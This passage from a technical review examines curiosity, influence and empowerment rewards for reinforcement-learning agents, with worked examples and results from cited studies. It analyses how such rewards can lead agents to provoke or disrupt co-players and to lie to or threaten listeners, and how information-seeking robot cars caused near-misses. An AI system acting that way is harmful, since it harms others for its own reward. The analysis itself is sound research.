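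According to the paper, every forecaster has limits that a policy can learn to exploit almost anywhere. The agent can get its surprises from a fixed object if the forecaster can't reliably predict exactly when the next touch will come. The prediction-error agent in Montezuma's Revenge did something similar when it went back and forth between two rooms. Another agent may be a richer source of surprise, but a curious agent can find surprises without one.

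In three sample episodes from late in training, reward built up faster when an agent was touching its partner or the shadow than when it was touching the fixed object. The partner may therefore have been the better source of reward whenever the agent could find it. But the partner moved about in pursuit of its own reward, while the object stayed in one place. Agents may have favored the object because it was easier to find, not because it was more surprising. The experiment didn't separate these two possibilities.

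### Rewards that need a partner

The two agents did seek each other out when Fernando and colleagues replaced curiosity with rewards for being understood. Their imitation reward compares the changes in touch during the first five of an agent's last ten steps with those during the last five. An agent earns reward if it creates a pattern of touch by moving and then feels the same pattern while holding still, as it would if its partner had copied it. It also earns reward for copying a pattern that it felt while still. Under this reward, touches between the partners far outnumbered all others, though the exchanges became very repetitive.

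A looser version rewards each agent for influencing its partner and for being influenced by it. The patterns no longer have to match, but what an agent does must carry information about what it feels afterwards, and what it feels must carry information about what it does next. The agents again directed most of their touches at each other, with more varied exchanges. The number of touches had fallen somewhat by iteration 1,500 while the reward was still rising, so the agents were learning to make their exchanges more systematic rather than more frequent.

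Fernando and colleagues then removed the reward for being influenced. The agents met just as often because they learned to take turns influencing each other. An agent that came close enough to influence its partner also gave the partner a chance to respond. In another variant, every action took effect two steps late, so an agent had to anticipate its partner instead of reacting. The agents earned less reward but met even more often, and they learned to travel around the circle together.

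The design of the rewards makes these results less surprising. The imitation and influence rewards both require something to change while the agent itself holds still. A fixed object can't do that, so it earns the agent no reward, and the shadow earns it only a little. The agents did not have to discover that others are interesting, because the design had already excluded fixed objects, the main alternative. The rewards also depend on hand-chosen features and on the assumption that each agent already knows which touches it caused.

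In the last test, a private signal told the first agent in each episode which half of the circle the second agent should be in. The first agent gained a point for every step the second agent spent there and lost one for every step elsewhere. The second agent got no reward from this task. It didn't cooperate without the influence rewards, but with them the first agent learned to lead it to the correct half by interacting with it. This worked less well when neither agent had a reward for being influenced. So an agent's interest in another can help that other agent steer it, even towards an outcome that doesn't benefit the agent being steered.

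### Why the results differ

The two experiments rewarded different things. The agents on the circle received a reward for confident mistakes but none for learning to predict each other. That reward is closer to prediction error, which failed in all eight settings that Kim and colleagues tested, than to learning progress. Neither experiment tested learning progress on the circle, so the null result there is not evidence against it.

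The co-players also differed. The spheres followed fixed programs, and the curious agent could improve at predicting them just by keeping them in view. On the circle, both agents were learning, and they had to be in the same place to meet. Each also had to infer what it had met from a series of touches, whereas Kim and colleagues gave their agent the exact coordinates of any sphere in view.

Even with coordinates, Kim and colleagues had to build knowledge of the co-players into the model. A single forecasting network for all the spheres had failed, so they gave each sphere, or each interacting pair, its own network. In the regression, the kind of model had no significant effect on where the agents looked. This result doesn't support the idea that co-players lose much of their appeal when the model is badly suited to them, as one might expect with a learning-progress reward, which depends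 on the model improving.

### Rewarding agents for meeting

An agent may not seek others out even if its training includes predicting them. In *Social Motivation for Modelling Other Agents under Partial Observability in Decentralised Training* (IJCAI 2023), Nguyen, Le and colleagues trained agents that could see each other only at close range. Agents that also learned to predict others met them about as often as agents that didn't. According to Nguyen and colleagues, an agent can go where nobody else is, since an empty scene is easy to predict, or it can ignore the others and pursue the part of the task that needs no coordination.

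One approach adds a reward that grows with the number of recent frames in which another agent is in view. In the adaptive version, the weight on this reward rises when task performance drops or when the agent predicts the other's actions poorly. The second condition resembles a prediction-error reward, but it covers only the other agent's actions, so unpredictable static on a television would not trigger it.

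Nguyen and colleagues tested the rewards in a game where each of two agents must reach the landmark that matches its own colour. An agent can't see its own colour and has to rely on a message from its partner. The table compares agents that all learned a model of the partner but had different intrinsic rewards. The middle column shows the typical probability that the model gave to what the partner did, calculated from the average logarithmic loss. Team reward is a negative distance, so values closer to zero are better.

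| Intrinsic reward | Probability of partner's actual action | Team reward |
|---|---|---|
| None | 29% | −17.39 |
| Count-based | 31% | −17.26 |
| Prediction error | 30% | −17.26 |
| Influence | 33% | −17.18 |
| Meeting, fixed weight | 43% | −16.82 |
| Meeting, adaptive weight | 42% | −16.64 |

The reward for meeting considerably improved the agent's knowledge of its partner, while general curiosity barely improved it. Some of this gain could come from seeing the partner more often, which makes its next action easier to predict. But the meeting reward also improved predictions when Nguyen and colleagues looked only at moments when the partner was visible. The reward hardly changed the team's result when agents had no model of the partner.

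The extra attention didn't harm the other agents in a second game, where two agents collected apples, some too heavy for one agent alone. The partners ranged from selfish to fully altruistic. Adding the reward for meeting to an agent that already modelled its partner did not lower either agent's average reward in any combination tested. However, the partners' policies were fixed, so they could not have learned to avoid or punish an agent that followed them around.

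### What else is in the room

A prediction-error reward can also draw an agent's attention to people if nothing else is less predictable. Barkan and Gordon (2018), in *Deep Curiosity Loops in Social Environments*, trained such an agent on the first eight seasons of the sitcom *The Big Bang Theory*. The agent could shift its gaze within the picture, and its reward was the error in forecasting the next frame. The forecaster was so simple that it learned to predict no change, and therefore anything that moved produced reward. The agent came to value faces and hands without being given labels for them. Measured against a standard face detector, its values separated faces from the rest of the picture with a score of 0.877, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

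Barkan and Gordon left out shots with much camera movement and removed captions from their footage, so most of the remaining movement came from people. As a result, the same kind of reward that drew attention to noise in all eight of the earlier settings drew it to people here. But it did so because they were moving, and a flickering screen would probably have drawn attention just as readily.

A prediction-error agent is therefore most likely to attend to a co-player when little else around it is unpredictable, and a change in the surroundings could redirect its attention even if its reward function stayed the same. Removing a noisy television from a room, for example, might make the agent more interested in the people there. For a learning-progress agent, noise matters much less than whether the agent can still get better at predicting the co-player. With either reward, an agent can end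 up attending to a duller object that is always within reach instead of a co-player that is hard to find or slow to respond.

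## When it pays to provoke a reaction instead of watching

A curious agent can often collect reward from a co-player just by watching it. Disturbing the co-player takes time that the agent could have spent on its task, so it is worthwhile only if the reaction is surprising enough to make up for the lost time.

### Surprise against cost

Take the logarithmic prediction-error reward from the matching-pennies example. Achiam and Sastry (2017), in *Surprise-Based Intrinsic Motivation for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, call it surprisal and add it to the task reward with a weight. If acting costs the agent c in task reward, then acting beats watching when

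β·(S_act − S_watch) > c

S_act is the average surprise of what the co-player does after the act, and S_watch is the average surprise if the agent leaves the co-player alone. This is the earlier formula for the advantage of an act, applied to a single step.

Suppose the sorting robot, when nobody disturbs it, picks up another parcel 95% of the time and stops to recharge 5% of the time. Watching this routine earns an agent that knows the odds

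S_watch = −0.95 ln 0.95 − 0.05 ln 0.05 ≈ 0.20 nats

When the agent bangs the door, the sorter is equally likely to shut it, back away, freeze or sound an alarm. These four reactions have an entropy of ln 4 ≈ 1.39 nats, so banging the door gives the agent 1.19 nats more than watching. If the agent loses 0.5 task points by going to the door, banging it increases its total reward once the curiosity weight β exceeds 0.5/1.19 ≈ 0.42.

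Designers often use much smaller weights. Achiam and Sastry set theirs to 0.001 for most of their simulated robots, and at that weight the extra surprise would be worth only 0.0012 task points. But reward was very rare in their tasks. An agent that has not yet found any task reward gives up nothing by spending its time elsewhere, so c is zero and any positive β is enough to make provocation worthwhile. Provocation should therefore be most likely early in training, or whenever the agent has nothing useful to do.

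### What happens as the forecasts improve

The agent has to learn how the sorter reacts. Suppose it starts by treating the four reactions as equally likely, then estimates the chance of each as (times seen + 1)/(bangs so far + 4). The table compares a sorter that always shuts the door with one that picks one of the four reactions at random each time. The penalty for a bang is still 0.5, and the agent already knows the undisturbed routine.

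| Bang | Surprise, fixed reaction | β needed | Surprise, varied reaction | β needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1.39 | 0.42 | 1.39 | 0.42 |
| 2nd | 0.92 | 0.70 | 1.44 | 0.40 |
| 3rd | 0.69 | 1.01 | 1.46 | 0.40 |
| 5th | 0.47 | 1.84 | 1.48 | 0.39 |
| 10th | 0.26 | 7.8 | 1.48 | 0.39 |
| 14th | 0.19 | none is enough | 1.46 | 0.40 |

If the sorter always shuts the door, banging is better than watching for only the first bang at β = 0.5 and the first five at β = 2. By the fourteenth bang, the reaction is more predictable than the undisturbed routine, so watching is better even if banging carries no penalty. If the sorter varies its reaction, banging can remain better than watching indefinitely at β = 0.5. The β needed to make banging worthwhile even falls at first, because small errors in the agent's early estimates add surprise.

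An agent that plans with its own forecasts bangs a little longer than it should. After one bang, it assigns a probability of only 2/5 to door-shutting, so it expects 1.33 nats from the next bang but gets 0.92 when the door shuts. At β = 0.5, it would bang three times on the predictable sorter before stopping.

If the reward is instead learning progress, measured as the gain in log probability from updating on the reaction, the first bang yields 0.47 nats with either sorter, so β must exceed 1.06 for even that bang to be worthwhile. By the hundredth bang, the reward is about 0.0003 for the fixed reaction and 0.03 for the varied one, and neither sorter is worth disturbing. The reward can also vanish too early. In one of Achiam and Sastry's tasks, a simulated car on a hill, the forecasts converged so quickly that the learning-progress reward was exactly zero.

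Achiam and Sastry argued that the surprise left over from random outcomes may not matter, because the agent should find its task reward long before its forecasts are perfect. The sorter example is less reassuring because the agent has already found its task and gives up half a point for every bang.

Their method also reduces the weight when surprises are large, dividing it by the average bonus whenever that average is above 1. This would do little to protect the sorter. If an agent with a starting weight of 0.5 banged at every step, its bonus would average 1.39 nats and its weight would fall to 0.36, too low to make banging worthwhile. But the weight rises as the agent bangs less often, and it is back at the threshold when the agent bangs on about five steps in six.

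### Reactions that come late or last

The condition above covers one step, but a reaction can start later or last for several steps. If the sorter responds ten steps after the bang and the discount factor is 0.99, the threshold rises only from 0.42 to 0.47. If a single bang disrupts the sorter's routine for ten steps, with 1.19 extra nats at each, the threshold falls to about 0.04. Acts that set off a long chain of unpredictable behaviour are therefore the most attractive to a curious agent that plans ahead.

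An agent that looks only one step ahead may never act. Movellan's *An Infomax Controller for Real Time Detection of Social Contingency* considers a robot that can make a sound and must find out as quickly as possible whether anyone nearby responds to it. Right after making a sound, the robot hears only itself, which is uninformative, so a controller that maximises the information from the next step stays silent forever. A controller that plans over 40 steps makes a sound and then waits for an answer.

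That controller needs to watch as well as act, because without quiet periods it couldn't tell an answer from background noise. It makes a sound only when it isn't still waiting for an answer to the last one, and only when it is about nine times as uncertain about the response rate as about the noise. With delays typical of human replies, it made a sound every 5.92 seconds on average. This is close to the 5.83 seconds between vocalisations for a ten-month-old infant sitting in front of a responsive robot, but the infant's figure comes from only 43 seconds of behaviour.

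### Surprising is not the same as informative

Movellan's controller is rewarded for reducing its uncertainty about one question, not for surprise itself. Suppose the sorter has one of two goals, which the agent considers equally likely. Banging the door draws one of the four reactions at random whatever the goal, so the reaction carries 1.39 nats of surprise and no information about the goal. Blocking a conveyor belt makes the sorter turn left if it has one goal and right if it has the other. The turn carries only 0.69 nats of surprise, but all of it is information about the goal. A prediction-error agent would therefore bang the door, while an agent rewarded for learning the goal would block the belt.

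In *Provoking Opponents to Facilitate the Recognition of their Intentions*, Bisson, Kabanza and colleagues (2011) give an explicit rule for when a program should provoke an opponent to work out its goals. For each event it could trigger, the program simulates the opponent's possible reactions and calculates how much they would reduce the entropy of its beliefs on average. It provokes the opponent only if it is uncertain enough to begin with and the expected reduction is large enough, and otherwise waits.

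In 500 simulated scenarios with scripted opponents, the program gave the correct goals an average probability of 0.946, compared with 0.762 for a program that only watched. It also recognised them sooner, by about a fifth of the length of the opponent's plan. Provoking sometimes made a wrong guess look more likely temporarily. The rule doesn't account for how a provocation might harm the program later, and Bisson and colleagues warn that provoking could leave it vulnerable.

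A robot can get the same information more gently. In *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition*, Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues (2026) have a robot steer a person towards situations where different goals call for different next actions. Someone making pancakes and someone making muffins both start by mixing batter, so watching that step reveals little. The robot looks for actions that bring forward the point where the recipes diverge while still making progress on the meal. In hide-and-seek, a robot seeker using the same idea caught the hider sooner than one that explored at random or simply closed in whenever the hider was visible. Ghose and colleagues criticise methods that seek information without enough regard for the person's goal, because a robot using them takes many wrong actions.

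### The missing term

The condition doesn't include the act's effect on the co-player. At β = 0.5, banging on the unpredictable sorter leaves the agent about 0.09 units better off each time, whether the sorter loses nothing or drops ten parcels. The sorter's loss matters only if it changes the agent's own reward, for example through retaliation that reduces what the agent gains from the next bang. Harm may even go along with higher reward, since a co-player has little reason to react to something that doesn't affect it, but this is conjecture.

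Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues (2016), in *Information Gathering Actions over Human Internal State*, wanted a self-driving car to find out whether a nearby driver was paying attention. They rewarded it for reducing the entropy of its belief about the driver, and added a weighted task reward that included avoiding collisions. The car learned little by staying in its lane. With the information reward, its planner had it nudge into the driver's lane, brake in front of the driver or inch into an intersection, because attentive and distracted drivers would react differently.

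Eight people then drove against the car in a simulator, sometimes watching the road and sometimes playing a game on a phone. The car judged their attentiveness more accurately when it probed them than when it only observed. It also backed off when a distracted driver failed to react, but this was because of the separate task reward. Neither part of the reward, as described, counted the time an attentive driver lost by having to brake for no reason. Sadigh and colleagues did not test whether people would accept being probed.

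These probes fit the definition of provocation, although the designers wanted the information for a good purpose. They should stop sooner than a prediction-error agent's probes would, because the agent can learn only a limited amount about one driver. But each new driver renews the reward, so the probing could continue indefinitely on a busy road.

Chen, Hsu and Lee (2018) measured the danger more directly in *Guided Exploration of Human Intentions for Human-Robot Interaction*. Their robot car had to learn whether another driver was aggressive or conservative, and earned a bonus for actions likely to change its belief about the driver. The other driver kept a steady speed and revealed nothing if the car waited, but when the car started to cut in, a conservative driver slowed down and an aggressive one might accelerate.

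Chen and colleagues ran 200 simulations of each scenario, using driver models learned from ten people. When the cars started at a safe distance or a low speed, the exploration bonus got the robot car to its goal sooner, and fewer than 2% of runs included a near-miss, meaning the cars came within one second of colliding at their current speeds. When they started close together and fast, the same bonus caused many near-misses. At the intersection the rate exceeded 35%, the figure reported in a study of ordinary urban traffic. Chen and colleagues had already picked the bonus weight, β, that worked best for this car, so a badly chosen weight doesn't explain this. Scaling the bonus down for manoeuvres that a careful human expert rarely made cut the near-misses significantly.

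### A robot dog and an adult out of reach

The cars' designers gave them a model of how people react and rewarded them for using it. An agent can also discover for itself that its actions draw reactions, as Oudeyer and Kaplan found with the robot that came to prefer vocal exchanges. The robot, a dog-shaped Sony AIBO, was on a play mat with two toys. It could bite an elephant's ear attached to the mat and hit a hanging soft toy that was too far away to bite. A second, preprogrammed AIBO played the adult and was too far away to bite or hit. When the first robot made a sound while looking at the adult, the adult repeated the sound at a lower pitch.

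The robot had no task reward, so by acting it gave up only the chance to do something else. To compute its learning-progress reward, it divided its experience into regions of similar situations, trained a separate forecaster for each, and compared each forecaster's recent average error with its average 15 predictions earlier. It usually chose the action whose region had shown the most improvement, but on 35% of steps it chose at random.

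Oudeyer and Kaplan describe four stages in a typical run, which lasted about half a day:

| Stage | What the robot mostly did |
|---|---|
| 0 | Moved at random, usually without facing any object |
| 1 | Tried one kind of action at a time, such as biting, in all directions |
| 2 | Bit the ear and hit the hanging toy |
| 3 | Made sounds towards the adult and listened to its imitations |

During stage 1, the robot tried to bite the adult and barked at the elephant's ear. Biting the adult never had any effect, so the outcome was easy to predict and brought no further learning progress. The robot then moved on to actions that had an effect. Sounds came last because their pitch and duration vary continuously, which makes them harder to predict than whether there is something in the robot's mouth.

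The robot stopped trying to bite the adult because the adult was out of reach, though its reward did not discourage biting. If the adult had been within reach, a bite would have registered on the same sensor as biting the ear, and might have held the robot's interest for about as long. A yelp in response would have given the robot more to learn. Nobody tested this, though it would only have required rearranging the play mat.

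The final stage shows a learning-progress agent settling on acts that draw a response. Oudeyer and Kaplan saw a similar order in most of their runs, though no two were identical and they had no statistics yet. They also concede that the only possible effect of the robot's voice was to make the adult answer. The robot started without this information, but in this set-up there was little else for it to learn about making sounds.

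### Pointing at a caregiver

Doyle and colleagues gave their virtual infant more ways to get a reaction. The infant shared a room with two balls and a caregiver, and it could turn, move and rotate its arm joints. It started a game by pointing, which meant facing the caregiver or a ball with an arm held straight out for five time steps. If it pointed at the caregiver, the caregiver played hide-and-seek. If it pointed at the pink ball, the caregiver rolled the ball to it, and if it pointed at the green ball, the caregiver threw the ball around the room and chased it. If the infant didn't point, the caregiver stood and watched until the episode ended after 2,000 steps.

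There was no task reward here either. Doyle and colleagues trained three agents with different random seeds for each curiosity reward and recorded the percentage of episodes in which the infant started each game:

| Reward | Hide-and-seek | Rolling | Chasing | Any game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (random actions) | 30% | 9% | 0% | 39% |
| Prediction error | 7% | 64% | 2% | 73% |
| Ensemble disagreement | 38% | 35% | 14% | 87% |
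| RND | 15% | 53% | 23% | 91% |
| Learning progress, model from a fixed number of steps ago | 23% | 14% | 4% | 42% |
| Learning progress, lagging copy | 7% | 3% | 4% | 14% |

The random agent's 39% shows that starting a game doesn't prove the agent was seeking the reaction, since an infant that flails about will sometimes point by accident. The disagreement and RND agents also moved around the room far more than the others, which may have given them more chances to point at things. But the random agent almost never started the chasing game, while these two did so in 14% and 23% of episodes, so accident is unlikely to explain everything.

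One of the learning-progress agents did about as well as chance, and the other did much worse. Before a game starts, the caregiver stands still and offers very little to learn. An agent that follows its recent progress may therefore keep moving its own arms and never find out what pointing does. This explanation is speculative, but it fits the condition for provoking, since the agent needs an estimate of S_act before the comparison can favour acting, and it has to try the act to get one.

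The prediction-error agent used the caregiver mainly to get the pink ball. It pointed at the ball, waited for the caregiver to roll it over, and then spent most of the game batting it between its arms. Its predictions of the ball stayed poor despite the practice, so it kept earning reward. Doyle and colleagues treat this as a form of the noisy-TV problem.

The caregiver example also complicates the idea that an agent acts on another to see its reaction. The caregiver's reaction was necessary, but most of the surprise came from the ball afterwards. If the ball had been within reach from the start, the agent might have ignored the caregiver altogether. A busy co-player would still lose time whenever such an agent summoned it, even though watching the co-player was not the main source of reward.

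In a second experiment, with disagreement agents, Doyle and colleagues varied how likely the caregiver was to respond, from 1% to 99% of episodes. Agents with a responsive caregiver learned to predict the balls and the caregiver better in scenes from responsive rooms, and did only slightly worse in scenes from unresponsive ones, so the reactions taught them something useful. The same design could also test whether the agents pointed for the sake of the response. If they did, they should point less when the caregiver rarely responds.

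Neither the adult AIBO nor the caregiver had a reward to lose, so neither could be harmed. They never retaliated, and their scripted responses stayed the same however often the agent triggered them. Both experiments therefore show agents eliciting reactions, but not provoking anyone.

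## Rewards for influencing or controlling other agents

Instead of rewarding curiosity, a designer can reward an agent for being able to control a co-player's behavior, or for changing that behavior, even in entirely predictable ways. In experiments, these rewards have mostly improved teamwork, though usually among agents that had something to gain from working together. Most of the reward formulas don't distinguish between helping a co-player and harming it.

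### How the influence reward works

In *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018), Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues reward an agent for causally influencing a co-player's next action. They weight this influence reward, c, by β and add it to the agent's task reward, as they would a curiosity bonus.

To calculate c for agent k and co-player j, one starts with the probability of each action j might take, given what k just did. The next step is to replace k's action with others it could have taken in the same situation (counterfactual actions) and work out j's probabilities after each. The average of all these probabilities, weighted by how likely k was to take each action, is j's marginal policy. This is the best forecast of j's action for someone who doesn't know what k did. The influence reward is the gap between the two forecasts:

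c = D_KL[p(a_j | a_k, s) ‖ p(a_j | s)]

The first term is j's policy given k's action, and the second is j's marginal policy. D_KL is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the sum of p ln(p/q) over j's actions, where p and q are each action's probabilities under the first and second forecasts. It is zero when the forecasts agree and grows as they differ more. With several co-players, the agent adds up the divergences.

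For example, suppose an agent raises its arm half the time. A co-player goes left with probability 0.9 when the arm is up and 0.1 when it is down, so its marginal probability of going left is 0.5. Raising the arm earns the agent

0.9 ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.5) ≈ 0.37 nats

and keeping it down earns the same. The co-player might go left because a raised arm means there is food to share, or because it is fleeing from a blow. The agent earns 0.37 nats either way, because the calculation doesn't include the co-player's own reward.

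A threat can earn more reward than an invitation if it works more reliably. If the probabilities of going left are 0.99 and 0.01, the reward is 0.64 nats, but at 0.8 and 0.2 it is 0.19 nats. Whether co-players flee more reliably than they accept offers depends on the co-players, but an influence reward would favour whichever response was more reliable.

Jaques and colleagues prove that the average influence reward equals the mutual information between the two agents' actions, which measures how much one action reveals about the other. The agent therefore gets no influence reward from a co-player that acts at random regardless of what the agent does. This protects the agent from the noisy-TV problem, at least if its estimates of the co-player's policy are accurate.

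The agent also earns nothing if it always takes the same action, because the other agent's marginal policy is then the same as its policy given that action. The table shows how the reward changes if the agent in the first example raises its arm more often.

| Share of steps with arm up | Reward for arm up | Reward for arm down | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| 75% | 0.12 | 0.79 | 0.29 |
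| 90% | 0.03 | 1.24 | 0.15 |
| 99% | 0.0003 | 1.69 | 0.02 |

The rarer action always earns more, so the reward pushes the agent back towards an even mix. This gives the agent a lasting reason to switch between actions that get different responses, rather than settle on one effective action.

### Disturbing a predictable co-player

The influence reward affects the robot that bangs the sorter's door very differently. Suppose the sorter's reactions to a bang never occur when it is undisturbed, and it finishes reacting by the next step. If the robot bangs with probability b, its influence reward is −ln b for banging and −ln(1 − b) for leaving the door alone, whether the sorter always shuts the door or picks one of four reactions at random.

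If each bang still costs 0.5 task points, the robot's average total reward per step is highest when

b/(1 − b) = e^(−0.5/β)

At β = 0.5, the robot would bang on 27% of steps and be about 0.16 units better off per step than if it never banged. At β = 0.1, it would bang on only 0.7% of steps. Unlike with prediction error, β does not have to exceed a threshold, and banging remains worthwhile as long as the sorter keeps responding.

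This fits the definition of provocation because the sorter loses time and the robot gains from the sorter's reaction. However, the result is calculated rather than measured, and the robot would stop earning the reward if the sorter learned to ignore the door.

### Experiments with apples

Jaques and colleagues tested the influence reward in two games with five agents, where each apple an agent collects is worth one point. In Cleanup, apples grow only if agents clean a river, but an agent can't collect apples while cleaning. In Harvest, apples grow back faster when more apples are nearby, so picking too many destroys the supply. In both games, an agent gains in the short run by leaving the cooperation to others. Agents can also fire a beam that takes one point from the shooter and 50 from the target.

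In the first experiment, some agents received the influence reward and the others didn't. The influencers chose their actions first in each step, so the others could respond immediately. The training program calculated the reward directly from the others' policies. Jaques and colleagues compared these groups with ordinary learning agents and with agents that could see each other's actions but got no reward for influence.

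In the second experiment, every agent could send a symbol to all the others at each step. The influence reward trained only the part of the network that chose symbols, while the part that chose movements learned from task reward alone. The comparison agents had the same channel but learned to use it from task reward.

In the third experiment, agents did not need access to each other's policies. Each agent trained a model to predict the others' next actions and used it to estimate how they would have responded if it had acted differently. It was rewarded only for influencing agents it could see, because its predictions for those were more accurate. Jaques and colleagues note that this could encourage agents to stay close to each other. The comparison agents trained the same model but did not receive the influence reward.

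In all three experiments, the groups with the influence reward eventually collected more than their comparison groups, with five random seeds for each. The table gives the final collective reward for these groups and for an earlier method that penalised agents when their rewards differed too much from the group's.

| Agents | Cleanup | Harvest |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary learning agents | 89 | 485 |
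| Penalty for unequal rewards | 275 | 750 |
| Influence through actions | 190 | 1,073 |
| Influence through messages | 166 | 951 |
| Influence using a learned model | 392 | 588 |

In one Cleanup run, an influencer learned to move only when going for an apple and to stand still otherwise. The others could tell from its movements whether there were apples outside their view, and it gained influence because this information was useful to them. Ordinary agents kept wandering while they waited for apples, so their movements were much less informative.

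In a smaller test, the influence reward led more directly to helping. One agent was trapped in a box, and another could open it or go on eating from an unlimited supply of apples. Ordinary agents never opened the box once training had settled, while agents with the influence reward opened it in 88% of episodes. A free co-player has more ways to respond than a trapped one, which may be why freeing it earned so much reward. But the box could not be shut again, so the test can't show whether an agent with the influence reward would keep its co-player free.

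### How much the apple results show

These results are good evidence that an influence reward can improve cooperation, but weaker evidence that it rarely leads to harassment. Jaques and colleagues searched over many training settings, including β, and reported the ones with the highest collective reward. A setting that made agents harass each other would probably have scored badly and been left out. The influence groups also did better when averaged over the five best settings, but those settings were selected in the same way.

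The successful groups probably did not use the beam often, since each hit would have taken 51 points off the collective total. The total could still hide milder harm, such as one agent getting in another's way. Jaques and colleagues partly addressed this by multiplying the collective reward by a measure of equality, and the influence groups still scored higher. However, they had excluded Harvest runs in which one agent failed to learn to collect apples. Such runs scored well because one fewer agent was depleting the supply.

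The best influence weights for agents with a learned model were 0.62 in Cleanup and 2.52 in Harvest. At these weights, the robot in the sorter example would bang the door on 31% and 45% of steps, respectively. The comparison with the sorter is rough because the games reward other things, but both weights are far above the one Achiam and Sastry mostly used for surprise. In Cleanup and Harvest, agents could evidently gain influence without giving up much task reward. Provocation is more likely where disturbing others is the easiest way to affect them.

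### Whether listeners are safe because they can ignore messages

Jaques and colleagues acknowledge that an agent may be able to influence another in a non-cooperative way, depending on the task and the balance between task reward and influence reward. They argue that a message channel avoids this problem because the listener can ignore messages. Since the listener's movements depend only on task reward, it should learn to respond only to messages that help it earn more of that reward.

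The message experiment partly supports this. An agent's influence was above its own average in fewer than 10% of steps, so listeners seem to have responded selectively. Across 100 combinations of training settings and random seeds, agents that were more influenced by messages also tended to earn more task reward, with a correlation of 0.67 in Cleanup and 0.34 in Harvest. Good training settings might have raised both influence and reward, though, so the correlations don't prove that listening increased reward.

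Jaques and colleagues add that the result may depend on agents meeting repeatedly, since a speaker that lies would lose its influence over time. To see why repeated meetings matter, suppose an apple is equally likely to be on the left or the right, and only the speaker can see it. A listener that ignores the speaker finds the apple half the time. If 70% of speakers are honest and the rest always lie, a listener that can't tell them apart does better by believing every message, since it then succeeds 70% of the time.

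A liar has as much influence over this listener as an honest speaker. If the liar names each side equally often, it earns ln 2 ≈ 0.69 nats per message, while the listener's chance of finding the apple falls from 50% to zero. The listener can ignore the message but has no way of knowing that it should. Listening helps on average but can still hurt the listener in a particular meeting.

The influence reward alone gives the speaker no reason to lie, but suppose a successful lie lets it take the apple, worth one task point. If the two agents never meet again, the speaker loses no influence by lying, so the lie is worthwhile at any β, the weight on the influence reward. If they meet at every step and a single lie would permanently end the listener's trust, the speaker loses 0.69 nats of influence per step from then on. At a discount factor of 0.99, that loss totals about 69 nats, so the influence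 reward deters the lie unless β is below about 0.015.

Lying would stop working if it became common enough. Once half the speakers lie, believing them is no better than guessing, so listeners that are still learning should begin to ignore them. Listeners that have finished training would remain vulnerable.

Threats are a problem even in repeated meetings. Suppose a message means "leave this apple or I may fire the beam", and the speaker carries out the threat with probability p. The listener risks a 50-point fine for a one-point apple, so it does better to obey whenever p is above 2%. The message helps the listener avoid an expected loss, but the listener would have been better off without the speaker. Jaques and colleagues trained their agents' movements, including the use of the beam, on task reward alone, so an agent got no direct influence reward for carrying out a threat. An agent that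 got the influence reward for both messages and actions might be rewarded for doing so.

### Changing what others can reach

Influence rewards can also target a co-player's situation instead of its choices. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Influence-Based Multi-Agent Exploration*, published at the ICLR conference in 2020, reward agent 1 when its position or action makes agent 2's next state more likely than usual:

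r = ln[p(s₂′ | s₁, a₁, s₂, a₂) / p(s₂′ | s₂, a₂)]

One of their tasks is a maze with two rooms, where a door opens only while an agent stands on a switch. Both agents have to reach the other room, so one must hold the door open for its partner, and the partner must then hold it open from the other side. Suppose agent 1 is on the switch 10% of the time when agent 2 tries to go through the door. Opening the door then earns agent 1 ln(1/0.1) ≈ 2.30 nats, while leaving it shut earns 0.11.

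If agent 1 is on the switch 90% of the time, the rewards reverse, and stepping off to block its partner earns 2.30 nats. The influence term rewards whatever makes an unusual difference to the partner, including blocking it. In the experiments, agent 1 would also have lost the shared task reward by blocking its partner, since neither agent earned anything until both were through.

Wang and colleagues also developed a version that considers how good the new situation is for the partner. It adds the partner's immediate reward to the expected value of the partner's future rewards, scaled by how much agent 1 increased the chance of reaching them. This gives agent 1 less incentive to put the partner somewhere useless. But the partner's rewards include its own curiosity reward, so surprising it with something new could still count as a benefit, even if that interrupts its task.

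In a second maze, only one of three doors led to a room with task reward. After 7,400 training updates, agents with the simple influence reward still treated the three doors alike, while those with the value-based reward had singled out the useful one. Both versions also did well when two agents had to push a heavy box together, while the comparison methods struggled to earn any reward. Wang and colleagues used five random seeds for each test. All the tasks were fully cooperative.

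### Changing what others see

In *MIR* (mutual intrinsic reward), Chen, Luo and colleagues (2025) reward an agent for causing its teammates to observe something new to them. For example, if a teammate is waiting at a locked door, unlocking it changes what the teammate sees. In one version, the agent's reward depends on how much a teammate's RND error, the measure of unfamiliarity described earlier, has risen since the previous step. The agent also gets an ordinary reward for seeing new things itself. It gets a large mutual reward only if its own novelty is high compared with its teammates', which is meant to stop agents from neglecting their own exploration.

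The tests used 15 grid mazes in which agents earned task reward only when the whole team reached the goal. Adding the mutual reward to a method based on RND raised the best average score in ten mazes, lowered it in four and left one unchanged. One of the largest gains was in a 16-by-16 maze, where the score rose from 0.44 to 1.25 out of a possible 2. Adding it to another novelty method raised scores in 14 mazes and lowered them in one. Chen, Luo and colleagues warn that the mutual reward may make agents worse at difficult tasks that don't require teamwork.

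Outside a team, this reward could encourage an agent to disturb strangers. An agent that banged the sorter's door would earn reward as long as the opening door was unfamiliar to the sorter, even if the sorter ignored it. The reward would fade as the sorter got used to the door, but could return with a different noise or a different sorter. Nobody has tested this, and the mazes offer little evidence because annoying a teammate there had no lasting advantage.

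*PIMAEX* (2025) rewards agents for influencing others towards new states. This gives an agent less reason to draw the same response from a co-player repeatedly, but more reason to push the co-player into situations it hasn't been in before. This can help or harm the co-player, depending on the situation.

### Empowerment as a measure of control

An influence reward pays for effects an agent actually has, while empowerment measures the effects it could have. Guckelsberger, Salge and Togelius (2018), in *New And Surprising Ways to Be Mean*, define the n-step empowerment of an agent in state s as

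𝔈 = max I(S′; A)

A is a sequence of n actions, S′ is what the agent will observe afterwards, and I is the mutual information between them. The maximum is over all the ways the agent could choose its actions. This maximum is the capacity of a channel in which the agent sends actions and receives observations.

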